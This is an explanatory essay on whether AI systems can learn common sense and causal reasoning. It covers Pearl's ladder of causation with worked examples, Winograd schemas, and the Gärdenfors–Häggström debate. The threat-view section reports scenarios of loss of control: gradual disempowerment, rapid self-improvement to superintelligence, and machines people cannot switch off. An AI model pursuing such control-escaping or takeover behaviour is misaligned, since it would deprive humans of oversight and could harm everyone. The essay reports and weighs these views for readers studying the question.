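# Whether AI systems can acquire common sense and causal reasoning

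## The dispute over AI as a tool or a threat

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), common sense means the knowledge of objects, people and everyday events that nearly all adults share, and the ability to apply it to new everyday situations. Causal reasoning means working out what causes something, what an action would change, and what would have happened if things had been different. Whether machines can acquire these abilities is a scientific question, but it also matters to the dispute over whether AI is a tool or a threat. On the tool view, AI systems remain instruments whose dangers come from how people use them, while on the threat view they may come to act against human interests in ways people cannot stop. Some people hold the tool view because they think machine learning finds patterns without any grasp of why things happen, and that such a system could never rival people.

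In Lund University's *AI lacks common sense*, an article from October 2024, Peter Gärdenfors, professor emeritus of cognitive science at the Swedish university, says that a two-year-old is better at causal thinking than an AI system. He says that AI systems need human supervision because they go wrong in strange situations outside their training, and that the risk comes from people misusing them. In *Why AI won't take over the world* (2024), he lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the mathematician Olle Häggström among his opponents. All three expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and warn of it.

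### How the systems learn

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning. Engineers supply examples instead of writing rules for the task, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its outputs fit the examples. Uppsala University's *Fantastic artificial average intelligence* (2025) uses the common illustration of cats and dogs. It is hard to state exactly what distinguishes the two animals, yet a system trained on many pictures of both can tell them apart very well. The program is usually a neural network, in effect one enormous formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Griffiths, in *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain*, dates the first dramatic success of ever larger networks to 2012, in identifying images, and traces the chatbots of late 2022 to the same approach.

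A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, a training program gives the network part of a passage from a huge store of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the network gave the correct token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 1/2, and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. The program then changes each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process with more text many billions of times.

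Nobody enters facts or causal laws by hand in this procedure. The finished network contains them only insofar as learning them lowered the penalty, and the two sides disagree about how much it could learn this way. Häggström (2023), in *Are large language models intelligent?*, rejects the argument that a system trained only to predict words can do nothing else, because it confuses what a system is trained to do with what it then does. Evolution "trained" human beings to leave descendants, but a road-safety adviser who recommends seat belts is not merely trying to procreate. The objection defeats that argument but doesn't establish what any particular network has learned.

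Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of training. The system produces an answer or an action and receives a score, and training changes the network so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The score can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs correctly or a chess game ends in a win. The difference matters a good deal for causal reasoning because predicting text gives the network only a record of what other people wrote, whereas the data in reinforcement learning depend on what the system itself did, so they can in principle carry information about what follows from an action.

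An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Developers now commonly build one by placing a language model in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as to search the web or run a program, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next instruction. A model running in such a loop with access to a computer is plainly an agent, but the same model is hardly one when it works as a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

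Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark score means little without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would reach on average, which is 25 per cent on questions with four options and 50 per cent on questions with two. On two-option questions, a system that knows a share q of the answers and guesses the rest will score q + (1 − q)/2 on average, so a score of 60 per cent corresponds to knowing 20 per cent of the answers. Gärdenfors also points out that an AI system can get top marks on an intelligence test if its makers are allowed to train it on similar material. The same problem may affect any benchmark whose questions, or close variants of them, were in the training text.

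### Gärdenfors's case in separate claims

Gärdenfors prefers to talk about common sense rather than intelligence, a concept he calls "inane and limited". In his book *Kan AI tänka?* ("Can AI think?"), he uses the word *förnuft*, which might just as easily be translated as "reason". His concept is accordingly broad, covering craft skill and good judgment as well as everyday knowledge. It includes at least five claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

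1. **AI systems do not grasp cause and effect.** His example is the preschool child who finds out what happens when you bite a friend. The child can come to know why the friend is crying, what another bite would do, and that without the bite there would have been no tears, which covers all three parts of causal reasoning as defined above. In his academic work Gärdenfors stresses the first part. Gärdenfors and Lombard (2025), in *Agency at a distance*, argue that learning to go backwards, from an effect to its cause, is central to human causal learning, because people use tools that act at a distance in space and time. A system that only foresees the results of familiar actions would therefore not satisfy him.

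2. **AI systems have not learned from bodily experience.** Small children learn by falling, building with blocks and throwing things. As a statement about how a text-trained model came to be, this is simply true. The testable part is the implied consequence, that a system without such a childhood will lack what the childhood teaches, and one can check that by asking for predictions about blocks and falls.

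3. **AI systems cannot read intentions.** A two-year-old understands why one person is waving and another is swatting away a fly, where an AI system, according to Gärdenfors, registers two hand movements. He gives sarcasm as a further case. Psychologists have methods for studying this in infants, and researchers have carried them over to machines: the AGENT test, which Downes, in *Can AI learn to reason about the world like children?*, describes, is meant to assess how well AI systems can infer what others are trying to do, something babies manage before they speak. Gärdenfors also says that the systems have no intentions of their own. That is another matter, and a test of reading intentions does not settle it.

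4. **AI systems cannot cope with novelty.** Here he has two versions. In the essay he borrows the psychologist William Stern's definition of intelligence as a general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life, and says that AI systems cannot handle cases outside the domain of their training. One clear success would refute that. In the interview he says something milder, that the systems have more difficulty with new problems than, say, an experienced pilot does. To test the milder version one has to measure how far performance drops as the cases get stranger, and to decide what counts as strange for a system whose training text covers much of the internet.

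5. **AI systems depend on people.** If people switched a system off, or refused to cooperate with it, it could not carry on by itself. This claim concerns power, and it is not really about thinking at all. It could hold for a system with flawless causal reasoning, as long as people control the switch, and it could fail for a system with very little common sense that people had come to rely on too heavily to turn off.

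Other scientific bodies made similar statements at about the same time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) says that most AI methods rely on correlation, are bad at distinguishing cause from effect, and are not very good at adapting to entirely new circumstances. MIT EECS's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (November 2024) reported research in which even the best language models formed no true model of the world and could fail unexpectedly on tasks similar to ones they managed. But there was no consensus that the matter was settled. In *Can AI have common sense?*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) treated their title question as unanswered and called for new benchmarks to answer it.

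Gärdenfors is more guarded in his book *Kan AI tänka?* than in the interview, where he says flatly that AI will not take over the world. According to Bergström's (2025) review of the book, Gärdenfors finds no decisive argument that AI could reach the general cognitive competence of human beings, and none that it could not.

Gärdenfors, in *Bibliography*, dates the English version of his essay to 21 March 2024, and Lund University published its article on 14 October 2024. The essay discusses ChatGPT, Bing AI and Bard, and counts it as a limitation that language models work only with text and cannot see the person they are talking to. Systems that take in images and speech have since become ordinary, and developers have made far more use of reinforcement learning and of agents. His present-tense claims about what AI systems can do therefore need checking against the systems of 2025 and 2026.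 Some of his reasons, however, do not depend on which systems exist. He endorses, with reservations, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that no mathematical model can capture the system from which human intelligence arises. If sound, that argument would apply to every future system as well.

### The threat view

Häggström set out the opposing case in Lund on 13 May 2025. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) describes two ways people could lose control, one slow and one fast.

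The slow scenario begins with the ideal of the "human in the loop", in which AI assists and a person always has the last word. Häggström worries that the person may become a hindrance. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov launched a form of chess in which human players could consult a program. For years a human with a program was stronger than the program alone, but by the late 2010s it had become almost impossible to beat an opponent who simply copied the computer's moves, and interest collapsed. Häggström sees a hint of the same pattern in a study in *Nature*, in which doctors with access to an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did by itself. He grants that the study was narrow, since it covered only diagnosis through a text interface. If the pattern spreads, though, pressure for efficiency will lead firms to remove people from decisions, competitors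 that keep them will go out of business, and eventually people will no longer take part in running society. Researchers call this process gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own.

The fast route is through software. Häggström cites the AI safety organisation METR, which measures the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. That length rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, doubling every seven months on average. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 35, though Häggström cautions that such an extrapolation is very uncertain. The curve has not flattened so far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in its version of May 2026, lists one system at 16 hours or more, which METR considers the limit of what its present tasks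 can reliably measure. Once AI systems develop AI as well as the best human engineers do, companies can run hundreds of thousands of copies. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, this leads within months to superintelligence, AI far beyond human beings in every relevant ability. The scenario has two endings, one in which humanity is extinct by 2030 and another in which things go much better.

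Häggström thinks that alignment decides between such branches. Alignment means making sure that the first really powerful systems have goals that give enough weight to human welfare. He sees no convincing plan for achieving it and wants an emergency brake on the most powerful systems until there is one. He also quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who in 1960 imagined a machine so powerful that people could not turn it off once they had started it. Wiener's scenario directly contradicts Gärdenfors's fifth claim.

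Häggström says that nobody knows when AGI will come, but that the possibility that it will come within a few years should be taken seriously. This is a less confident position than the one Gärdenfors attributes to his opponents, that AGI will come soon. Häggström's *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (Fri Tanke, 2023), an afterword to one of his books, says that the consequences of AI may be almost limitlessly good or may end in extinction. Others share his concern about extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent people called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

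The two Swedes are closer on one point than their titles suggest. Gärdenfors complains that people already let simple systems make choices for them, such as which YouTube videos to watch, and he writes in his book that if AI and robots take over, it will possibly be because people are too stupid. This is close to gradual disempowerment. The remaining difference is whether people could still take back the decisions they have handed over.

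### Two questions and four positions

Whether AI systems can reason about causes is a separate question from whether they are dangerous in themselves, and people hold more or less every combination of answers.

- **No causal reasoning, no danger beyond human misuse.** This is Gärdenfors's position, at least in the interview.
- **Causal reasoning, and danger.** Häggström belongs here. He takes the behaviour of language models as fairly strong evidence that they contain a world model, that is, information from which the consequences of events and actions can be computed.
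- **No causal reasoning, and danger all the same.** In 2023 the computer scientist Judea Pearl told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and that he had no idea how people might control a truly general AI. Strictly, his two answers concern different machines, a present one and a future one.
- **Causal reasoning, no danger beyond human misuse.** The closest holder is Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. As Liberal.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports, he maintains in his book *What Is Intelligence?* that AI is real intelligence, and he is also one of the four writers behind Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. "Real intelligence" is a broader claim than causal reasoning, so the fit is approximate.

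One can also hold the tool view without deciding whether AI can acquire common sense and causal reasoning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity in the summary given by the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025). They expect it to affect society gradually and, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), conclude that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Showing that some model reasons well about causes would not refute this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues instead that gradual effects would not show that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

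The argument that AI is safe because it lacks causal reasoning assumes that a system would need this ability to overpower people. Häggström rejects that assumption. He says the key issue is when AI becomes sufficiently better than people at a sufficiently broad range of skills that matter for taking power, such as language and software development, and he does not think tying a shoelace is one of them. Nor would excellent causal reasoning be enough to make a system a threat. The system would also have to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people would have to be unable to correct or stop it.

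Even the first question may not have a yes-or-no answer. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unfamiliar in humans. Comparing AI with a two-year-old assumes something like a single order of development, in which anyone with the more advanced abilities also has the basic ones. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a system might work out the side effects of a drug and still be wrong about what happens to a cup at the edge of a table, so researchers would have to examine each kind of causal question separately.

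## Deciding what kind of causal question is being asked

Researchers usually sort causal questions with Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Pearl turned to cause and effect after concluding that probabilities alone could not express it. The ladder has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining.

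Each rung has its own notation, in which capital letters such as X and Y stand for variables and small letters for their values. On the rung of association, P(y | x) is the probability that Y has the value y among cases where X has the value x. A doctor uses this to judge how likely malaria is, given a fever. On the rung of intervention, P(y | do(x)) is the probability that Y will have the value y if someone sets X to x from outside. An example is "Will my headache go if I take an aspirin?" On the rung of counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′. "Did the aspirin stop my headache?" is a counterfactual question because the answer depends on whether the headache would have gone without the pill.

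Questions higher in the hierarchy are also harder to answer. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on the university's website, researchers can estimate interventional expressions from randomised trials, but they can compute counterfactuals only if they have structural equations or know some of their properties.

### Structural causal models

Pearl gives these expressions an exact meaning with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how direct causes and chance produce each variable. A dice game used by Bareinboim and colleagues illustrates the model's four parts, U, V, F and P(U). Someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces only their sum X and their difference Y.

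- U is the set of background variables, which factors outside the model settle. In the game they are the numbers on the two dice, U₁ and U₂.
- V is the set of variables that the model explains, here X and Y.
- F is the set of equations, here X ← U₁ + U₂ and Y ← U₁ − U₂. The arrow replaces the equals sign because causation runs one way: the dice produce the sum, and the sum does not produce the dice.
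- P(U) gives the probability of each background state, here 1/36 for every pair of numbers.

The probability of an observation is the total probability of the background states that lead to it. When two fair dice are rolled, let X be their sum and Y their difference. The difference is 0 in six of the 36 equally likely states, so P(Y=0) is 1/6. But a sum of 2 can come only from a double one, so P(Y=0 | X=2) is 1.

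An intervention changes the model itself. The operator do(X=2) replaces the equation for X with X ← 2 and leaves everything else unchanged. In the game, the announcer says "two" whatever the dice show. Misreporting the sum has no effect on the difference, so P(Y=0 | do(X=2)) is still 1/6. The sum and the difference are related only because both depend on the same dice, so setting X to 2 has different consequences from observing that it is 2. A common cause that relates two variables in this way, although neither affects the other, is a confounder.

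Counterfactuals need one more step than interventions, because we must first use what happened to infer the background conditions. Pearl often illustrates this with a firing squad. A captain signals (C=1), two riflemen A and B fire if and only if he does (A ← C, B ← C), and the prisoner dies if at least one of them fires (D ← A or B). Suppose the prisoner is dead, and we ask whether he would have lived if A had not fired. His death implies that the captain signalled. We then replace A's equation with A ← 0 and work through the remaining equations. B still fires, so the prisoner would still have died. The intervention do(A=0) alone would leave open whether the captain signalled.

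The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct, although he agrees with Pearl that deciding which way the causal arrows point should be separate from estimating the size of the effects. The doubt seems most serious when nobody can say what setting the variable would involve, as when asking whether an employee would have been promoted if they had been a different gender. It is much less of a problem for actions such as taking a pill, flipping a switch or dropping a cup.

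### Two worlds with the same observations

Suppose that half of a population takes a vitamin pill (X=1), and that a researcher records who is healthy a year later (Y=1). In the "pill world", people toss a coin to decide whether to take the pill, and the pill raises the probability of being healthy from P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 to P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8. In the "habit world", the pill does nothing. Half the people have careful habits (Z=1), which the researcher cannot see. Careful people always take the pill and careless people never do, so X ← Z. Health depends only on habits, and the probability of being healthy is 0.8 for careful people and 0.2 for careless ones.

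The researcher's records contain the same proportions in both worlds:

| | Healthy | Not healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Did not take it | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Now a government gives everyone the pill. In the pill world, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8. In the habit world, the intervention removes the equation X ← Z but leaves people's habits unchanged. Half of them are still careless, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same share would be healthy if nobody took the pill. A million more records would not help the researcher tell the two worlds apart, since they would only confirm the four proportions in the table.

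An experiment would help. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets the pill, habits no longer determine who takes it, and the experiment carries out the do-operator physically. Measuring the confounder often helps as well. If Z is the only confounder, P(y | do(x)) equals the sum, over the values z, of P(y | x, z) × P(z). This means comparing people with the same habits and then averaging over habits. The comparison fails in this case because there are no careful people without the pill.

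Observed data can even make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented disease to which a quarter of the population has a natural resistance. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who does. Without the drug, 70 per cent of the resistant and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors do not see the resistance, but they mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people have. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive and only 32 per cent of untreated ones, so the drug looks excellent. But only 25 per cent of patients would survive if everybody were given the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody were.

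The doctors, however, are prescribing well. Under their prescriptions 44 per cent of all patients survive, more than would survive if everyone or no one were treated. Counterfactual questions show the benefit of their choices. The drug would have saved only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died, and it would have killed about 89 per cent of the untreated patients who survived. An AI system that learned from these records to predict who survives could be very accurate and still give the official disastrous advice.

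### Two worlds with the same experiments

Experiments also cannot distinguish between some causal mechanisms. Suppose a researcher assigns a treatment X by tossing a fair coin, and a hidden fact about each patient, U, is set by another fair coin toss. In the no-effect world, recovery is Y ← U, so the treatment is irrelevant. In the switch world, recovery is Y ← X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1.

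| World | U | Recovers if untreated | Recovers if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-effect world | 0 | no | no |
| No-effect world | 1 | yes | yes |
| Switch world | 0 | no | yes |
| Switch world | 1 | yes | no |

In both worlds, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, so no trial of the treatment, however large, can distinguish the two worlds. They differ in whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment. In the no-effect world, her recovery means that U is 1, so she would have recovered anyway. In the switch world, it means that U is 0, so she would have stayed ill without the treatment. P(Y_{X=0}=1 | X=1, Y=1) is therefore 1 in the no-effect world and 0 in the switch world.

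In the switch world, the treatment cures half the patients and harms the other half, so the two effects cancel out in the average. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar example of a patient who took the treatment and died, where whether the treatment is to blame depends on the same difference between the worlds. The experiment narrows the answer a little. Only half the patients recover when treated, so the share saved by the treatment may lie anywhere from zero (the no-effect world) to one half (the switch world). In Molak's podcast episode *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, recorded in 2024, Pearl said that combining experiments with records of what happens outside them can narrow such ranges further, and he recommended decisions about individual patients as the field's next direction.

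### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that examples like these are the normal case. For a given structural causal model, a higher rung *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with it about everything on the lower rung also agrees with it about everything on the higher. Information from the lower rung would then be enough to answer questions on the higher one. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the rungs stay distinct for almost every model: if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that it has a collapse is zero. They conclude that answering a question on one rung requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one. The proof covers models without feedback loops whose variables have finitely many possible values.

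In the step from seeing to doing, every model has an alternative that produces the same observations but different effects under intervention. The usual way to build this alternative is to let a single hidden variable produce all the observed ones, as careful habits did in the example of the pill. For the step from doing to imagining, the proof changes how the model responds in a few background states, so that the results of all experiments stay the same but the outcomes for individuals change.

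This upper step has exceptions, and they may matter more for common sense than the theorem suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a model in which X is a coin toss and Y ← X with no added randomness. Experiments then show that Y always equals X, so no other model that fits the results can have different counterfactuals. The same is true of a lamp that lights whenever its switch is down, and roughly true of a cup that falls when someone pushes it off a table. A system that knew what actions do in ordinary surroundings could probably get many everyday counterfactuals right without knowing anything more.

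Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since most of the field consists of working out which assumptions make it possible. If the researcher with the vitamin records knows that nothing affects both pill-taking and health, and that health does not affect pill-taking, then P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x) and the answer is 0.8. If the researcher in the second example knows that the treatment never harms anyone, then an average effect of zero means it helps nobody, which rules out the switch world. Causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference*.

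Such assumptions often take the form of a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, study when one can compute an answer on a higher rung from such a diagram and information from lower rungs. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, review ways of combining datasets from different populations and kinds of study. Under mild-looking assumptions, programs can recover part of the diagram from observations, but not always all of it. A chain in which X causes Z and Z causes Y can produce exactly the same statistical patterns as a chain in which Y causes Z and Z causes X, even though changing X affects Y only in the first.

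The theorem is about information, so it applies to a statistician or a two-year-old just as it does to a neural network. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more computing power nor more data of the same kind gets around it. But a child who has bitten a friend has a different kind of data, because the child chose to bite.

### Whether machine learning is curve fitting

Pearl made his best-known criticism of AI in Quanta Magazine's interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He said that the achievements of deep learning, meaning machine learning with many-layered neural networks, amount to fitting a curve to data, and that the approach was stuck on the level of associations. He was still impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. He proposed giving machines models of reality, which people would program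 in perhaps ten years. Later, machines would propose and test their own models. In a newspaper article that month, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine-learning programs could not determine whether the rooster's crow makes the sun rise or the sunrise makes the rooster crow. In a technical paper, Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

"Curve fitting" is a fair description of training, but whether the trained system can answer only associational questions depends on where its examples come from. A curve fitted to ordinary health records estimates P(y | x), while the same kind of curve fitted to records from a randomised trial estimates P(y | do(x)), because the trial assigns treatment at random.

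So the charge was right about Pearl's examples, systems that label pictures as cats or tigers. But it was already too broad in 2018, because some programs had learned games from the results of their own moves. Bareinboim and colleagues, who are Pearl's allies, place reinforcement learning on the intervention rung in their table.

### What text and practice add

By September 2023 Pearl had changed his mind about language models. He told Mackenzie that he had to reconsider his proof that observation cannot answer causal questions, because he had overlooked that the training text might contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore" for these models.

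The theorem still holds. A language model learns associations between words, but those words include reports of experiments, explanations of how things work, and stories about what would have happened otherwise. Associations among statements about the world are different from associations among the things themselves. A reader can learn which of the first two worlds is real from one sentence stating that only careful people take the pill. A sentence about how the treatment acts in the body might distinguish the no-effect world from the switch world, which no report of a trial could do. The language model has received information from the higher rungs, as the corollary requires, through text written by people who had done the experiments. Most of what human beings know about causes also comes from other people, as Pearl acknowledged in the same interview.

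Pearl tried his firing squad puzzle on ChatGPT. At first it told him that shooting people is dangerous. Then it said that the prisoner could still have died, assuming that the second soldier received the signal and acted on it. It gave what Pearl called an A+ answer only after he spelled out that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill. He told Molak that he had to repeat assumptions that already followed from the story. The result is hard to interpret. Pearl supplied much of the structure himself, which counts against the system, and the puzzle is in his bestselling book, so a system could also get it right from memory. He still prefers such toy problems to the large causal benchmarks others have built, because with four variables he knows the right answer.

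Even so, Pearl maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, meaning no structure into which it could fit new knowledge. He predicted that it would need prompting from scratch for another problem with the same causal structure, such as one about inoculations. Anyone can test that prediction, though it concerned a 2023 system. The claim that ChatGPT lacked a causal model is harder to check because it concerns the system's internals. However, researchers have since proved that an agent that copes well enough with changing conditions must have learned something like a causal model. In 2024 Pearl compared what language models do to a salad of associations among causal models that people had written, and admitted that he did not know how the salad works.

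Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that language models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but not his mathematics. They distinguish causal reasoning based on data from causal reasoning based on knowledge, and say that Pearl overlooked the latter. That seems right, but they also report that he admitted his idea of the ladder was wrong, which goes further than what he told Mackenzie. They regard a language model's causal answers as pattern recognition without real insight, but leave open the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself only very abstract pattern recognition. If so, "mere curve fitting" would no longer distinguish machines from people.

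Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning stands at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program that has played many games can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, which is knowledge about interventions. In his view, reinforcement learning falls short of the full second rung because, without a causal model, the program can't infer anything about a move it has never tried, or work out what would happen if it did both A and B when it has only tried each separately. The distinction is useful, but it assumes that the program learns only a list of results from practice. Researchers have to check case by case whether a trained network has also learned some of the mechanism that connects those results.

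### Pearl's position in 2026

Harris (2026) interviewed Pearl again in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, episode 453 of the podcast *Making Sense*, released on 16 January 2026. In the transcript, Pearl says that language models are impressive but do not bring general intelligence much closer, and that more data and computing power will not get them past the mathematical limits. He says they summarise models of the world that people have written. From hospitals, for instance, they get the interpretations of doctors who already understand the disease. When Harris asked whether one could add the hospital data as well, Pearl answered that one cannot get causation from correlation.

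This is compatible with what Pearl said in 2023. Text lets a system repeat causal knowledge that somebody already has, but raw observations do not let it discover new causal knowledge. The limit on raw observations applies equally to the doctors, who could not work out the drug's effect from the records without a trial or some prior knowledge. A language model that reads both the doctors' textbooks and the hospital's records has prior knowledge as well as observations, and one that can order a trial can also get experimental evidence. Pearl's forecast about scale therefore needs a further premise, that such systems can only summarise existing models and cannot use them to build new ones. The causal hierarchy theorem does not supply this premise, which is a claim about what particular systems can do that only tests can settle. Much of the press still repeats Pearl's older charge. For example,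 TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, written after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, describes today's systems as an advanced form of curve fitting and does not mention that Pearl has revised his view.

Pearl still does not support the tool view. In 2023 he told Mackenzie that he used to feel safe about AI because people take a similar risk with teenagers, and education mostly works. He no longer thought the comparison held for a machine millions of times faster, which might try dominating the world, as *Homo sapiens* dominated the Neanderthals, and enjoy it. He wondered whether ChatGPT's stupidity was a blessing. In January 2026 he saw no computational obstacle to a general AI that takes over, and could not imagine a design that would guarantee its alignment with human survival. He reasoned that any intelligent system has to explore its surroundings, like a baby finding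 out why one toy makes a noise and another does not, and those surroundings include people.

Pearl was equally blunt in September 2026. Pepperdine Graphic's *Pepperdine Hosts Two-Day Human-Centered AI Conference* quotes him as saying that anyone who claims to be able to control AI "is talking nonsense". The only example he could give of a greater intelligence serving a lesser one was a mother with her baby. Pearl thus agrees with Gärdenfors that present systems lack something essential about causes, but this does not reassure him, because he expects somebody to supply what is missing.

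### Placing a question on the ladder

A test score for "causal reasoning" can mean very different things, so it is worth classifying the questions before looking at the number.

1. Rewrite the question in terms of X and Y, and decide whether it is about noticing X, setting X, or imagining a different X in a case whose outcome is known. Everyday wording hides the difference. "Are people who take the pill healthier?" is about association, "Does the pill make people healthier?" is about intervention, and "Did the pill keep Anna healthy?" is a counterfactual.
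2. List what the system had to go on. This includes facts stated in the question, similar material in its training text, and the results of any actions it could take.
3. Try to invent two worlds that agree on everything in that list and disagree on the answer. If this is possible, a system that got the "right" answer either shared an unstated assumption with the person who wrote the test or guessed.
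4. If the answer does follow from the list, check whether the system could have remembered it. Changing the story while keeping the structure, from riflemen to inoculations, is a simple way to find out.
5. Compare the score with the chance level for each rung separately, since a good average may come entirely from questions about association.

The procedure also clarifies Gärdenfors's example of the child who bites a friend. "Why is he crying?" could be either of two questions. Someone who comes into the room and guesses that he was bitten, because bites often precede tears, is reasoning by association, like the doctor who infers malaria from a fever. Saying that this bite produced these tears is a counterfactual claim. Inferring a cause from its effect, which Gärdenfors and Lombard regard as central to human causal learning, can therefore belong to the lowest rung or the highest, and a test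 of it has to specify which.

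## Testing everyday knowledge

Common sense is hard to test partly because people rarely write it down. Car washes, for example, don't put up signs telling customers to bring their cars. Testers have to invent questions about such things and decide what nearly all adults know. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) discusses a question in which Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened. Readers are supposed to see that Charlie is ungrateful, but the question might not work as well in a country where college is nearly free.

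Researchers also disagree about where common sense ends. Kocijan and colleagues count knowledge of knitting and farming as common sense, and regret that their own test hardly covers it. Gärdenfors includes craft skill too. Yet most people in a modern city know little about knitting or farming, so on a strict definition this knowledge is common sense only among knitters and farmers. By 2022 Ernest Davis, one of Kocijan's co-authors, had collected 157 benchmarks for common sense.

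Any such test also becomes less useful as its questions, or similar ones, enter training data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), systems now reach top scores within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years.

### Entering common sense by hand

The first plan for giving machines common sense was to tell them everything they needed to know. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. People could improve it by telling it new facts instead of rewriting it. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a sufficiently wide range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

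John McCarthy gave the example of a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. Given that the man's car is at home, that he can walk anywhere within his home, and that he can drive anywhere within the county, McCarthy's proposed program should conclude that he should walk to the car and then drive. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this doesn't follow. A taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel his flight. Someone would have to add a premise to rule out each possibility, and the list of premises has no obvious end.

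Douglas Lenat took on this problem in 1984, when he started Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering millions of everyday facts and rules by hand. An advantage of Cyc was that it could show the steps behind a conclusion. But nearly all everyday rules have exceptions, and somebody has to translate ordinary language into the program's notation before it can apply the rules. This translation can greatly affect performance. Kocijan and colleagues report that a reasoning program published by Sharma in 2019 solved 84.2 per cent of a set of common-sense questions when people prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software prepared the input automatically. Even the higher figure may overstate the program's ability, because the people who prepared the input already understood the questions.

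### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to need exactly this kind of knowledge. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in his thesis of 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, for example:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

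In the first sentence "it" means the trophy, and in the second, the suitcase. People see this at once, presumably because they know how things fit into containers. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what "it" refers to.

Swapping a single word was meant to defeat statistical tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun, or the noun that is more common in English, ignores the swapped word. It therefore gives the same answer to both sentences and gets exactly one of them right. Its expected score is 50 per cent, the same as for guessing. A program can only do better if its answer depends on whether the word is "large" or "small".

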